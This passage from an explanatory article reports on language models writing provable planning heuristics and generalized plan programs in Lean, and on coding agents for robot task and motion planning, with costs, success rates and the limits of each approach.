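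Writing a heuristic and its proof took an average of 70 minutes and $17.30 per domain, after which LeanPlan needs no model calls. About 120 direct attempts by GPT-5 cost the same but don't guarantee a shortest plan. LeanPlan's proofs do not cover unsolvable problems, and its checks rejected three of the 1,170 test problems.

Many domains require no search. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write one program per domain that produces a plan directly, and a Lean proof that its plans work for every valid problem. The Spanner program follows the rule described above, picking up every spanner and then using a different one on each nut. They obtained proofs for 12 of 13 domains, in 9 to 54 minutes each. For the thirteenth, Transport, the program solved every test problem they tried, but the model could not prove that it always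 would.

These programs come closest to abstraction in the strict sense, meaning a rule that provably holds whatever is substituted into it. But Stein and colleagues supplied part of the abstraction. They started from strategies that models had found in earlier work, revised them where necessary, and wrote the definition of a valid problem. The programs also don't always produce the shortest plan.

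Robot planning, where an agent must choose both the steps and the physical movements, has no such proofs, and the models' lead is larger there. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026) had coding agents write one program for each family of problems. In the 16 environments that had a hand-engineered planner, the planners averaged 47% success, while the agents averaged 56% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% with Claude Opus 5 and 95% with GPT-6 Astra.
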